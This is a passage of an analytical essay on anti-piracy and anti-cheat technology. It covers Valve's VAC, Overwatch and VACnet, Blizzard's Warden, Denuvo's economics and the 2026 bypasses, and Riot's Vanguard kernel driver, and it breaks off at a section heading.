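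It is hard to tell how much of the decline in illegal copying came from better service, because courts were closing large file-sharing services in the same years and connections and phones were improving. A dispute between Apple and the American television network NBC created a useful natural experiment. NBC took its programmes off iTunes in December 2007, while other networks stayed. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues estimated in 2010 that illegal downloading of NBC's programmes rose by about 11% as a result. The additional downloads were roughly twice NBC's previous iTunes sales, and its DVD sales did not change. Some viewers clearly preferred to pay when it was easy, and once they had learned to download illegally, they seem to have taken more than they used to buy. But most of the illegal downloading was already happening while the programmes were on sale, so one convenient shop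 that charged for each episode had not stopped most of it. A subscription with a large catalogue probably does better, because the next song or episode costs nothing extra, although the NBC dispute provides no evidence on this.

People also evaded the account system by sharing passwords. Netflix estimated in 2022 that over 100 million households were watching on someone else's subscription, compared with 222 million that paid. It had tolerated this for years while it was growing. In 2023 it began to restrict sharing in most of its markets and let subscribers add an extra member for a fee. Its subscriptions rose from about 232 million at the end of March to 260 million at the end of the year. Some of the increase came from a cheaper plan with advertisements, introduced a few months before the restrictions. Netflix could change the rule for everyone from its own servers, and the people it shut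 out had an easy legal alternative.

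## The first two decades of game anti-cheat, 2000 to 2019

An online game company can close any account from its own servers, as Netflix can. But the player's computer still has to draw the scene and report where the player aims, and cheats run on that computer. A wallhack shows the player where opponents are hiding, and an aimbot aims for the player. A bot plays the game unattended, which helps in games where characters grow richer and stronger with hours of play.

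How much harm a cheat does depends on the game. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* explained in March 2018 that Counter-Strike, Valve's team shooter, is especially vulnerable because its weapons are highly lethal and knowing an opponent's position is so valuable. Cheating can also spread from player to player. In ABC News' *Cheaters Never Prosper*, Todd Hollenshead of id Software, the maker of Doom and Quake, described a domino effect and compared it to doping in sport. The security firm NCC Group lists getting back at other cheaters among the motives for cheating, and notes that people who have cheated once are much more likely to do it again. Stopping one early cheater may therefore prevent several later ones, and a count of bans would not include that benefit.

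### Scanning for known cheats

Even Balance released PunkBuster, the first widely used anti-cheat program, in September 2000. It scanned the memory and files of the player's machine while the game ran. *Fighting cheaters in CoD 4* (2022), by someone who ran servers for the shooter Call of Duty 4, explains that each server's operator could choose whether to require PunkBuster. Even Balance also sent out bans from central servers, so a cheater caught on one game server could lose access to many others.

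PunkBuster needed support from the companies whose games it protected. Even Balance withdrew it from Counter-Strike in 2001 because Valve did not support it, according to Fandom's *Valve Anti Cheat*. Valve began writing its own system that year and released it in 2002 as Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC). VAC bans lasted 24 hours at first, then a year, then five years, and have been permanent since 2005. A cheater lost almost nothing from a one-day ban, and cheat sellers could learn at little risk whether Valve could detect their product.

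*Goals and methodology*, an older Valve guide for game developers, describes VAC as working much like a virus scanner. The operator obtains a cheat and picks a signature, a pattern found in the cheat but not in legitimate software. The scanner then searches each player's machine for that pattern. Such a specific match is rarely wrong, and a single copy of the cheat is enough to expose everyone who uses it, which in effect gives the defender a class break.

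Signature scanning requires a copy of the cheat, which is harder to get when the cheat has few customers. Suppose each customer's copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of reaching the operator, because somebody reports it or an employee buys it. The operator then has a 99.3% chance of getting a cheat with 5,000 customers in any month, but a 2% chance of getting one with 20. This is why Valve asks the public to send in private cheats in particular, meaning those not offered on a public website. Signature scanning does little against a small group that pays for its own cheat. It mainly limits how many people can share one cheat, which raises the price for each of them.

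A scanner's effectiveness also depends on the effort that goes into its list of known cheats. In 2024, Valve's guidance for other game companies stated that VAC looked only for cheats that a game's developer had reported, and that Valve did not search for them itself. A game could therefore carry the VAC label even if VAC checked it for very few cheats. By March 2026, Valve's *Anti-Cheat Integration* opened by describing bans that developers order themselves.

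Sellers can change a cheat until the old signature no longer matches, and then the operator has to start again. The Valve programmer John McDonald called this "the treadmill" in a March 2018 talk at the Game Developers Conference, which Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive* summarizes. Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), released in 2012, shared at least three quarters of its code with Half-Life 2, so adapting a cheat from 2005 to run in it took only about ten minutes.

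### The dispute over Warden

Warden, Blizzard Entertainment's scanner for World of Warcraft, became controversial in October 2005, when the security researcher Greg Hoglund reverse-engineered it. Hoglund (2005) reported in *4.5 million copies of EULA-compliant spyware* that Warden ran about every 15 seconds and that Blizzard's servers delivered it during play. Blizzard could therefore replace it at any time, much as film studios later replaced the BD+ programs on Blu-ray discs.

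Warden read the title of every open window and the code of every running program. Gary McGraw, who had written a book with Hoglund, explained that Warden turned the code into hashes and compared them with the hashes of known cheats. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different hash.

Hoglund had watched Warden read the email addresses of people he was talking to and the URLs of websites he had open. He pointed out that window titles could also contain credit card details, according to ISN's *Warcraft game maker in spying row*. The EFF called Warden spyware and objected that players had only Blizzard's word for what happened to the information, and that their consent was buried in a licence agreement few of them read. Blizzard replied that it had no plans to use the data for anything except catching cheats. Schneier (2005), in *Blizzard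 Entertainment Uses Spyware to Verify EULA Compliance*, considered the program "pretty benign" but still spyware, and worried that the next company to try this might be less benign.

A scanner can read window titles without collecting them, by comparing hashes on the player's own machine and sending back only the matches. But ordinary players could not check whether Warden worked this way. Hoglund's findings applied only to the version he inspected, and Blizzard could send out a different one the next day. The EFF's objection therefore holds even if everything Blizzard said in 2005 was true.

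Warden survived the dispute, but Sony BMG had to recall its copy-protected CDs a few weeks later. Sony BMG's program did more damage, but its customers also got nothing in return for having the software, whereas honest players wanted somebody to catch the cheaters.

### Waiting before the ban

An immediate ban lets a seller work out which version of a cheat the operator can detect. Valve therefore marked an account when VAC found a cheat and enforced the ban a few days later. According to *Goals and methodology*, one aim was to make it hard for cheaters to know whether Valve was detecting a cheat. More customers used the cheat during the delay, and many then lost their accounts at the same time. DirecTV had earlier used the same tactic when it waited to disable altered smart cards.

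The cost is that cheaters whom the operator has already caught keep playing. Suppose 1,000 people use a detectable cheat and each of them spoils four matches a day. With immediate bans, the operator might catch 200 before the seller warns the rest. The other 800 switch to a new version that the scanner does not recognize, and go on to spoil 3,200 matches a day. If the operator waits five days, all 1,000 spoil 20,000 matches between them and then lose their accounts. Waiting is better if the new version would have escaped detection for longer than

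$$\frac{20{,}000}{3{,}200} \approx 6 \text{ days}.$$

This assumes that banned players stay away. If they come back, the larger ban wave is less useful. After CS:GO became free to play in December 2018, a banned player could open a new account without buying the game again.

Secrecy also makes mistaken bans harder to contest. Valve does not disclose when it detected a cheat or which kind it was, and its support staff cannot lift a VAC ban. Valve removes bans that it decides were mistaken, as it did for 12,000 players in 2010, but a player who has not seen the evidence can do little to get a ban reversed.

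### Judging the play itself

A monitor on the game server can detect cheating without a copy of the cheat, and players cannot alter the monitor. FairFight, made by GameBlocks, ran on the server and compared players' results with statistical limits, flagging those that looked implausibly good. EA used it in Battlefield 4 in 2013, alongside PunkBuster. The limits have to be loose enough to avoid flagging the best honest players, so a cheater can do as well as those players without being flagged.

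People who know a game well can often see things in a recording that a statistic doesn't show, such as a player repeatedly aiming at opponents behind a wall. In 2013 Valve began letting experienced CS:GO players judge their peers through a system called Overwatch (unrelated to Blizzard's game). A reviewer watched eight rounds of a match, about ten minutes, with all names and chat removed. Rock Paper Shotgun's *CSGO Overwatch guide* describes four possible charges, and for each the reviewer had to choose between "insufficient evidence" and "evident beyond a reasonable doubt".

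Valve used a naive Bayes model to combine the votes and convicted only at a confidence of roughly 99.8%, according to Edgegap. Such a model starts with the odds that a suspect is guilty and multiplies them by a factor for each vote. For example, if a quarter of suspects cheat, the odds start at 1 to 3. If each reviewer votes to convict 80% of cheaters and 2% of innocent players, each vote to convict multiplies the odds by 80/2 = 40. One such vote raises them to about 13 to 1, or a 93% probability of guilt. Two raise them to 533 to 1, just over 99.8%, and three to more than 21,000 to 1.

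The model is "naive" because it assumes that reviewers err independently, but they all watch the same recording, so the real certainty is lower than the calculated one. Gamepressure's *Cheater Ring in CS:GO Kept Itself Safe for Years While Banning Others* reports that some reviewers also colluded to protect fellow cheaters and convict others.

PCGamesN reported that during the early test, reviewers found disruptive behaviour in 90% of the cases with many reports. By 2018 they convicted in only 15% to 30% of the cases players submitted. The earlier figure covered only the most heavily reported players, so the drop does not show that reporting got worse. But the later figure does mean that reviewers spent most of their time on cases that ended without a conviction.

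### VACnet

Over the years, Overwatch had produced thousands of recordings, each with a careful human verdict. In 2016 McDonald noticed that this data could train a neural network to predict the verdict from the recording, and Valve built VACnet to do this.

Valve started with aimbots because they take effect at a definite moment, when the player shoots. For every shot, VACnet received the changes in the player's horizontal and vertical aim from half a second before to a quarter of a second after. It also received the weapon, the distance and the result, such as a miss or a hit to the head. One shot provides very little evidence, so the network used 140 shots from eight consecutive rounds to estimate the probability that a human reviewer would convict the player.

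At this stage, VACnet only submitted cases to Overwatch, where human reviewers decided them, because McDonald did not want to impose a permanent penalty based only on a model's confidence. Reviewers convicted in 80% to 95% of VACnet's cases, so the same amount of reviewing produced roughly three to six times as many convictions as it did with players' reports.

Checking every player took a lot of computing. CS:GO had about 600,000 five-against-five matches a day, and each needed about four minutes of processor time, or 24 seconds per player. That was enough to keep about 1,700 processors busy all day, and Valve bought twice as many to allow for growth. PC Gamer put the cost at a few million dollars at least, compared with an estimated $120 million from sales of the game in 2017.

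The conviction rate measures how often reviewers upheld VACnet's accusations, not how many cheaters the network missed. It is also an easy test, because Valve had trained the network to agree with the reviewers who then judged its cases. If reviewers tended to mistake some style of play for cheating, VACnet would learn the mistake and send them more of it. The abstract of the talk, McDonald (2018), went further, stating that certain types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. It did not name the types or explain how Valve had counted them.

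McDonald described the system in detail to an audience that could have included cheat sellers. He thought this was safe because VACnet kept learning. If sellers changed their cheats to escape the network, human reviewers would still recognize some of the cheating, and their verdicts would go into the next round of training, which took about six hours. He could also easily change the number of shots and the time windows, which he had picked more or less arbitrarily. Retraining only works against new kinds of cheating if they keep reaching the reviewers, and a network that submits only what it already recognizes would not send them any. Valve avoided this problem by continuing to take players' reports, despite their low conviction rate.

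Each improvement still wore off as cheaters adapted. Right after a retraining, the conviction rate could briefly approach 100%. It was 99% for a while when Valve quietly extended VACnet to two-against-two matches in March 2018.

### Matching suspects with one another

Valve also had a way to reduce the harm from cheating without banning anyone. Its Trust Score, later known to players as Trust Factor, used people's behaviour in CS:GO and on Steam to predict whether they would be banned. The matchmaking system then tended to put players with similar scores together. McDonald said this reduced the "blast radius" of cheating but not the rate.

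To see who gains and who loses, suppose 1% of players cheat, each match has ten players, and the score divides players into two pools. The low-trust pool gets 80% of the cheaters and, by mistake, 5% of the honest players. Matches are random within each pool.

| Pool | Share of honest players | Cheaters in the pool | Honest player's chance of meeting a cheater in a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 100% | 1% | 8.6% |
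| Trusted | 95% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Low trust | 5% | 13.9% | 74% |

Averaged over all honest players, the chance falls from 8.6% to about 5.5%. Nearly everyone is much better off, but one honest player in 20 now meets cheaters in most matches. These players may never learn why, since nobody has accused them of anything. Newcomers with little history are the most likely to be put in the worse pool. Valve's real score separates players more finely than this two-pool example, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

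The approach has held up partly because it gives evaders little to react to. A ban is obvious, but a lower score only matches a player with somewhat more suspicious opponents. The operator can also act on weaker evidence, because an innocent player's score can recover.

### How much a server can see

A subtle cheat may leave hardly any trace in the play. Suppose a player normally hits with 20% of shots and a cheat raises this to 22%. Over 140 shots, the standard deviation of the hit rate from chance alone is about 3.4 percentage points, so the improvement can't be distinguished from luck. Over 10,000 shots, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points and the improvement stands out. But a server still can't distinguish a cheater who steadily hits 22% from a slightly better player unless it has a record of how the same person played before.

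More data cannot remove this limit entirely. Let $d$ and $f$ again be the shares of cheaters and of innocent players that a detector flags. If the detector sees only play, then

$$d - f \le \max_A \left[P(A) - Q(A)\right],$$

where $A$ is any set of possible recordings, and $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the chances that a cheater's and an honest player's recording belongs to it. The inequality holds because the recordings that the detector flags are themselves one such set. If a cheat made its user play exactly like an honest person, the right-hand side would be zero, and the detector would flag cheaters no more often than anyone else.

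Wallhacks come closest to this, because a player who knows where an opponent is hiding may just make better decisions. WIN.gg's *Valve used Overwatch to train machines to combat CSGO cheating* notes that wallhacks are harder to detect than aimbots, and McDonald conceded that subtle cheats remained a problem. Software can also learn to play like a human. Pearce and Zhu's 2021 paper *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* presented an AI agent that did this in CS:GO. It was only as good as the game's medium-difficulty computer opponents, which made it too weak to help a serious cheater, but AI has improved greatly since then.

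The limit also restricts cheaters, because someone who has to look like a skilled human to keep an account can gain only a skilled human's results. To most other players, this person seems like a strong opponent, which is far less frustrating than being shot through a wall every few seconds. Server-side judgement can therefore greatly reduce harm even while many cheaters escape it. It helps much less in tournaments and at the top of the rankings, where a small advantage decides who wins money.

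### Valve's system in 2025 and 2026

Counter-Strike 2 replaced CS:GO in September 2023 and kept VACnet as part of VAC Live, which can stop a match as soon as it detects a cheater. Under Valve's CS2 rules, a player with "irregular gameplay" and anyone who joined the match in that player's party are disconnected and cannot play for at least a day. This protects the other players at once, but unlike a delayed ban, it lets a cheat seller see within minutes that the cheat may have been detected. Valve is in effect relying on retraining its model faster than sellers can adapt.

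In December 2025 VAC Live cancelled a match of the professional player EliGE, who had 13 kills and 2 deaths after seven rounds, according to Dust2.in's *EliGE gets hit a VAC-Live cooldown*. EliGE lost only a day of play, but some permanent bans that winter were also mistaken. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reported that Valve reversed a small number of them in December and again in January. One of the people who complained in January, a designer of a map that Valve had just added to the game, was banned while playing on it.

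In July 2026 Valve fixed a fault that had let some cheaters avoid VACnet's checks. A cheat maker told rdy.gg (*VACNet update detects rage hackers and patches exploit*, 2026) that the fix might end blatant cheating in Premier, the game's main ranked mode, but that the least intrusive cheats still worked. This roughly fits the limits of detecting cheats from how people play.

In August Valve invited a limited group of players to label clips of suspicious play, each about three minutes long. Valve uses their answers to train VACnet, not to punish the suspect directly (Antipov, 2026, *Читеры в панике*). Colluding reviewers can therefore no longer convict or clear a particular player, although false labels could still teach the model to make mistakes.

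From October 9, players reported a surge of interventions by VAC Live, and cheat sellers advised their customers to stay out of ranked matches. Some complaints came from people who had used cheats on cautious settings. Detecting them would be a more important advance than catching blatant cheaters. Antipov cautioned that Valve had not confirmed an update or published the number of bans, and that nobody knew whether the new labels were connected to the surge.

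Players' impressions changed quickly. In September GamesRadar+'s *Counter-Strike 2 update adds new 3v3 mode, music, and chicken eggs* quoted a complaint that the game was "slowly dying without a working anti-cheat". By early December GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that obvious cheaters, once present in one match in three, had almost disappeared. Players, too, would miss less obvious cheaters, so their impressions cannot show how many of them remain.

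## Denuvo and the value of delay, 2014 to 2026

Single-player games have no matches for the publisher to monitor. The whole game sits on the customer's computer, and anyone who makes a working copy can pass it on. Since 2014, the Austrian company Denuvo, now owned by the security firm Irdeto, has sold publishers Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which is meant to delay the first working copy past the weeks when a game earns most of its money. EA, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony have used it.

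### A separate lock for each game

Denuvo ties a game to one computer. It fingerprints the customer's hardware and obtains a licence for that machine from a server. The game's code needs this licence to run, so the game won't work if the customer copies its files to another computer. Denuvo also runs parts of the game in a custom virtual machine, which makes it slow and tedious for an attacker to work out what those parts do. It installs no driver and has only the privileges of an ordinary program.

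Developers build Denuvo into each game separately, so someone who has removed it from one game has to redo much of the work for the next. In this respect Denuvo is closer to Schneier's mechanical locks than CSS was. But the darknet argument still applies within each game, because a crack (a version with the protection removed or disabled) runs on anyone's computer.

Denuvo mainly reduced the number of people who could make that first copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, apparently only two crackers worked on it between 2020 and 2025, first Empress and then voices38. Plenty of people were willing to try. iGuRu.gr's *The Scene, δέκα χρόνια μετά* (2026) describes a piracy community whose groups compete to release each title first, but hardly any of their members had the skill and patience to crack Denuvo.

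The time Denuvo kept games uncracked rose and fell repeatedly. Crackers needed about a month to break the first version in 2014, which was already unusually long. An improved version then held for about a year and a half, and the leading crackers almost gave up. They recovered in 2017, and cracks on the day of release became normal again. In 2018 Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation, and each game took weeks or months to crack until crackers caught up in 2019. After further updates, most of the games released between 2020 and 2025 stayed uncracked, and the rest were usually cracked well after release. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls a long period in which Denuvo was the only way to keep a big new game off private piracy sites for more than a few minutes.

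Denuvo's good years are weaker evidence for the technology than they look, because when two people do nearly all the cracking, protection times depend on their health, spare time and taste in games. A third capable person could shorten those times sharply even if Denuvo hadn't become any worse.

### Crack dates as a natural experiment

Publishers tend to buy Denuvo for games that they expect to sell well, so comparing protected games with unprotected ones is a poor way to measure what the protection is worth. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, instead compared 86 Denuvo games with one another, all released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some were cracked almost at once, and others late or never. In the abstract, which TweakTown quoted, Volckmann proposed to "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the date of a crack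 is unrelated to a game's sales prospects, then games of the same age that are still uncracked show how the cracked game would have sold without the crack.

Publishers rarely release weekly sales. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, Volckmann estimated them from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, from the average number of active players. Pirates aren't counted, because Steam accepts reviews only from accounts that have the game. But reviewers aren't typical customers. If the buyers lost to a crack are mostly enthusiasts, who also write many of the reviews, reviews will fall more than sales and the study will overstate the loss.

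The estimated loss depends heavily on when the game is cracked. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the shares below. The last column applies them to a game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks after release | 5% | $2.5 million |
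| Twelve weeks after release | near zero | about zero |

Delaying a crack from release week to the sixth week is worth $7.5 million to this publisher. Delaying it another six weeks adds at most $2.5 million.

A crack seems to cut weekly sales by a similar percentage whenever it arrives, so a later crack does less total damage because fewer sales remain. KitGuru puts the weekly loss at about 19% once a crack is out. If that is right, a total loss of 5% from a crack at six weeks means that roughly a quarter of a game's revenue (5/19) comes after that point.

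Press accounts disagree about what the study's mean of 15% and median of 20% measure. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* presents them as the fall in revenue for cracked games over the first twelve weeks. TechSpot describes the 15% as the average share of revenue that Denuvo protected across all the games. TechSpot's reading better explains why the median is above the mean. Protection that lasts saves a game about 20% of its revenue, so the median would be 20% if protection lasted for more than half of the games. Games cracked early, for which it saved little, would then pull the mean down to 15%.

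The accounts also leave some doubt about the near-zero loss at twelve weeks. Tom's Hardware describes the 20% as a loss of revenue during the first twelve weeks. If the study counted only revenue from those weeks, a crack at the end of them could hardly reduce the total, whatever happened to sales afterwards. But heise reports that games earn so little after three months that a crack makes practically no difference. That is plausible for most big single-player releases, but a game that sells steadily for years could lose much more from a late crack than the table suggests.

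### Were the dates random?

Volckmann looked for features that would predict an early crack and found none. Games with higher prices or better ratings were not cracked sooner, and TechSpot reports that popularity, genre and game mechanics made no difference either. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes the conclusion that "the characteristics of a game cannot explain its likelihood of being cracked".

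This supports the assumption but doesn't establish it. The finding applied to games that interested the cracking groups, and their interest was surely not random. If they preferred heavily advertised games, whose sales start high and drop quickly, part of the drop after a crack would have happened anyway, and the study would overstate the effect of piracy. If they preferred games that players kept recommending to one another, the study would understate it.

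Crack times also cluster by release year. A game released in 2017 was much more likely to be cracked on its first day than one released in 2021, because a different version of Denuvo protected it and different people were attacking it. Comparing the two would mix the effect of a crack with everything else that changed on Steam in four years. Comparing games from the same year avoids this, but with 86 games over more than eight years, there are only about ten per year.

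The small number of crackers makes the assumption more believable in one way, because when one person finishes a crack probably depends more on that person's life than on how a particular game is selling. Tom's Hardware also reports a strong correlation between the date of a crack and the date revenue starts to fall behind. If a game were going to sell badly anyway, there would be no reason for the shortfall to start in the week of its crack. The evidence that early cracks cause a substantial loss is therefore fairly good, though I would not rely on it to distinguish, say, a 15% loss from a 20% loss.

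### What an average delay is worth

A publisher has to decide about Denuvo before anyone knows when a crack will appear, so the average wait matters more than any single date. The revenue lost to a crack falls from 20% to 5% over about six weeks, so it halves roughly every three weeks. If it keeps halving at that rate, a crack at twelve weeks loses the publisher 1.25%, close to the reported "near zero". At the same rate, a publisher whose game is cracked $t$ weeks after release keeps a share $1 - 2^{-t/3}$ of the revenue at stake.

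Now suppose that cracks are equally likely to arrive in any week, with an average wait of $C$ weeks. Averaging over all possible dates gives the same formula that Felten used for AACS:

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{C}{C + L}, \qquad L = \frac{3}{\ln 2} \approx 4.3 \text{ weeks}.$$

For the $50 million game, which has $10 million at stake, the savings are as follows:

| Average wait for a crack | Share saved | Revenue saved |
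|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | $0.3 million |
| 4 weeks | 48% | $4.8 million |
| 13 weeks | 75% | $7.5 million |
| 52 weeks | 92% | $9.2 million |

The first version lasted a month in 2014, which would already have saved about half of the money. Extending the delay from three months to a year adds only $1.7 million.

The publisher has to weigh these savings against Denuvo's fees and the customers it drives away. Paying customers face activation limits and periodic online checks, and some single-player games may stop working if the activation servers ever close. Many players also blame Denuvo for stuttering and lower frame rates, which the company disputes. Volckmann's method can't measure how many people refuse to buy a game because of Denuvo, since every game in the study had it. For the $50 million game, each 1% of customers who stay away costs $500,000. With an average wait of four weeks,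 a boycott by just under 10% of customers would cancel the benefit, even before fees.

A publisher can limit these costs by removing the protection once it has served its purpose. Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, and TechSpot reports that several publishers, including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix, remove it some months after launch. Some reports claim that Denuvo's contracts include monthly charges or a charge for each activation, which would give publishers another reason to remove it.

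### The bypasses of 2026

In December 2025 a collective called MKDev demonstrated a new kind of bypass on the game Persona 5 Royal, using a hypervisor, which is software that runs beneath the operating system. Unlike a crack, which changes the game, the bypass leaves Denuvo's code in place. MKDev published its research, and other people soon applied it to newer games. According to Tom's Hardware, a bypass for Resident Evil Requiem appeared within an hour of release, and one for Crimson Desert appeared on launch day.

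A group called DenuvOwO released bypasses for dozens of games. Each game still needed some work of its own, but far less than a conventional crack, so protecting games separately no longer delayed attackers much. It was the closest anyone had come since 2017 to a class break, a single attack that works against all of Denuvo's customers.

The bypasses made users' computers less secure, because users had to switch off several of Windows' protections and give a piracy group's software almost complete control of their machines. Tom's Hardware warned that a popular release could leave hundreds of thousands of machines exposed, because few people would bother to switch the protections back on. Some of the best-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses at first. Within a few months, the bypasses' developers reduced the number of protections that users had to disable, and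 the distributors then relented.

Revenue depends on the risk of using a bypass as much as on when it appears. If only a quarter of the people who would download an ordinary crack accept that risk, a bypass on release day costs the $50 million game a quarter of $10 million, or $2.5 million, the same as an ordinary crack that appears six weeks after release. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real proportion, and Volckmann's data end in 2022, so the losses from the 2026 bypasses are unknown.

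Irdeto said in March 2026 that it was working on a countermeasure. It promised that the new version would not slow games down or reach below the operating system. One developer of the bypasses, Kirigiri, argued that Denuvo would never detect them properly under that restriction. Kirigiri had an obvious interest in saying so, but Irdeto had ruled out the most direct response in order to spare paying customers.

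There is little public evidence of what the countermeasure achieved. TechSpot reported that DenuvOwO took a few days instead of hours to bypass Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection, apparently because its protection was somewhat harder. On the curve above, a three-day delay saves a $50 million game about $0.9 million. PlayGround.ru's *Вышли новые версии гипервизор-обхода Denuvo для Assassin's Creed Shadows и Crimson Desert* shows that updated bypasses were still appearing in the summer, although both games were already on sale when Irdeto made its promise. DenuvOwO disbanded in September, after Denuvo took another cracker to court. Any fall in the number of bypasses since then could therefore be due to the countermeasure, the lawsuit or both.

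Conventional cracks, which do not require anyone to weaken Windows, also sped up in the same months. The cracker voices38 released five on one day in early September, after a pause of 21 days. Sobiraj (2026) inferred in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. Reusable tools weaken Denuvo's main advantage because they spread the work of one break over many games.

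The number of cracks exaggerates the damage, though. Many of the games that voices38 cracked, such as FIFA 20 and PES 2020, were years old and had little revenue left to lose. The cracks of that year's releases, including Pragmata and 007 First Light, probably cost their publishers much more.

### Suing an unknown person

On September 14, 2026, Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. Van der Sar believed it was the company's first suit against a cracker in an American court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Denuvo owns no copyright in the games, so it could not sue for infringement. It relied instead on the DMCA's bans on circumvention, which allow anyone harmed by a violation to sue, and argued that cracks damage its business, which is selling protection. None of the games' publishers joined the suit.

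Denuvo asked for damages and for an order that would also cover games not yet made. By the time it filed, voices38 had cracked several titles not on its list.

The company did not know whom it was suing, but it had linked a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles to the cracker. The Steam profiles looked promising because a cracker normally has to buy a game first, and purchases leave payment records. In October Denuvo asked the court for permission to demand information from all three platforms. The judge first told it to narrow its requests because they sought too much personal data, according to PlayGround.ru's *Суд потребовал от Denuvo сузить запросы на раскрытие личности Voices38*. The judge approved them on October 16.

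The companies' answers did not identify anyone. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord had only a deleted account with no email address, phone number or IP address. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve produced records for all seven Steam accounts, but the accounts had seven different email addresses, various billing names, and data pointing to countries from Germany to Kazakhstan. One of the accounts was marked as deleted on the day the judge approved the requests.

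In late November Denuvo asked for another 90 days to find the cracker, voices38. It planned to pursue the email and internet providers behind the Steam records, and was considering going after a private piracy site and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each release. Voices38 had written on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal". After a pause, new cracks followed, starting with Atomfall in October and including Phantom Blade Zero in November.

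The suit had more effect on people it did not name. A member of DenuvOwO cited the legal action as a concern when the group shut down, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that a large piracy forum also removed its links to the group's releases. But MKDev's research remains public, so another group could continue the work.

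Denuvo may also benefit without learning the cracker's name. If voices38 never appears in court, the company can seek a default judgment, which would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed. If it does find the person, it will benefit more because there are few skilled crackers. When two people crack all the games at the same pace, stopping one of them doubles the average wait for a crack. Increasing that wait from four weeks to eight would raise the share of revenue saved from 48% to 65%, which is about $1.7 million more for each $50 million game.

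### When delay is enough

Crackers have beaten every generation of Denuvo that they worked on for long enough, but publishers may still have been right to pay for most of them. Protection that eventually fails can be worth buying if it usually lasts until customers have paid for the game. By that standard, the bypasses of early 2026 were a serious failure, even though they had drawbacks for their users, because they arrived during the few weeks of protection that publishers were paying for.

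The argument depends on the protected value falling quickly. If $10 million is at stake and that value halves every three weeks, a six-week delay saves $7.5 million. If the value halves only every two years, as it might for a game that people keep discovering, the same delay saves about $400,000. If the value does not fall at all, the delay only postpones the loss by six weeks.

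## Anti-cheat in the operating system and in hardware, 2013 to 2026

Denuvo can pay for itself by protecting a game for a few weeks, but people who play an online shooter expect fair matches for as long as the game stays online. Valve tried to keep matches fair mainly by judging players' behavior on its own servers. Many of its competitors focused more on the player's computer and gave their anti-cheat software far more power over it than Denuvo has.

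### Why anti-cheat moved into the kernel

An ordinary Windows program cannot read another program's memory directly. It has to send a request to the kernel, which returns the data if the program has permission. A cheat inside the kernel can intercept the request and return false data, so an ordinary scanner finds nothing wrong. Phillip Koskinas, in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* (2026), a post for Riot Games, concedes that an ordinary program cannot tell "if Windows itself is the cheat".

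A driver is a program that lets the kernel work with a device such as a keyboard, and Windows normally loads one only if it carries a trusted signature. This keeps most cheats out of the kernel, but some properly signed drivers have flaws that cheat developers exploit. Koskinas counts hundreds of these drivers and notes that Microsoft can't block them all without disabling devices that people still use.

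Anti-cheat companies therefore wrote their own kernel drivers. By late 2023, seven of the 11 popular shooters in the study by Collins and colleagues had one. Most of these drivers started with the game, so a cheat that had entered the kernel earlier could already have hidden itself.

### What Vanguard gained by loading first

Riot released its shooter Valorant in 2020 with an anti-cheat system called Vanguard, whose driver loads when Windows starts. The driver checks other drivers as they load against a list of those that cheaters are known to exploit, and Vanguard shuts itself down if it finds a match. The game starts only if Vanguard has run continuously since the computer started, so a player who has switched it off must restart the computer before playing again.

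Vanguard can therefore rule out many cheats without recognizing them, including private ones that a signature scanner would miss. Koskinas reports that AI coding agents have produced more cheat programs than ever, many of them unique to one person. These programs still need a way into the kernel, and there are far fewer ways in than cheats.

The best public evidence on what Vanguard achieved comes from Riot's other big game, League of Legends, which did not use it until 2024. Koskinas, under the pen name mirageofpenguins, explained the change to the game's players in a post titled */dev*. For nearly six years League had relied on a protection that made its code hard to analyse. By early 2024 as many as one game in 15 worldwide, and one in five in some regions, had a bot or a player whose software did part of the playing. Players who used such software well won about 80% of their ranked games.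 Those whom Riot banned could buy a new account for about $2.

Riot once let banned players submit handwritten apologies, but within six months it had to re-ban 91% of the accounts it restored. Server-side detection was not enough either, because Riot's best models caught only 30% to 50% of aimbots from players' input.

In June 2026 Koskinas put the share of ranked PC matches with a cheater at about 0.7% for League and Valorant together. That is about a tenth of the earlier figure of one game in 15 (6.7%), but the two aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure covered League alone, included bots and was not limited to ranked matches. Both figures leave out cheaters whom Riot never caught. Vanguard probably explains much of the difference, but Riot has not published figures over time that use a single definition.

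### Fourteen tests on 11 games

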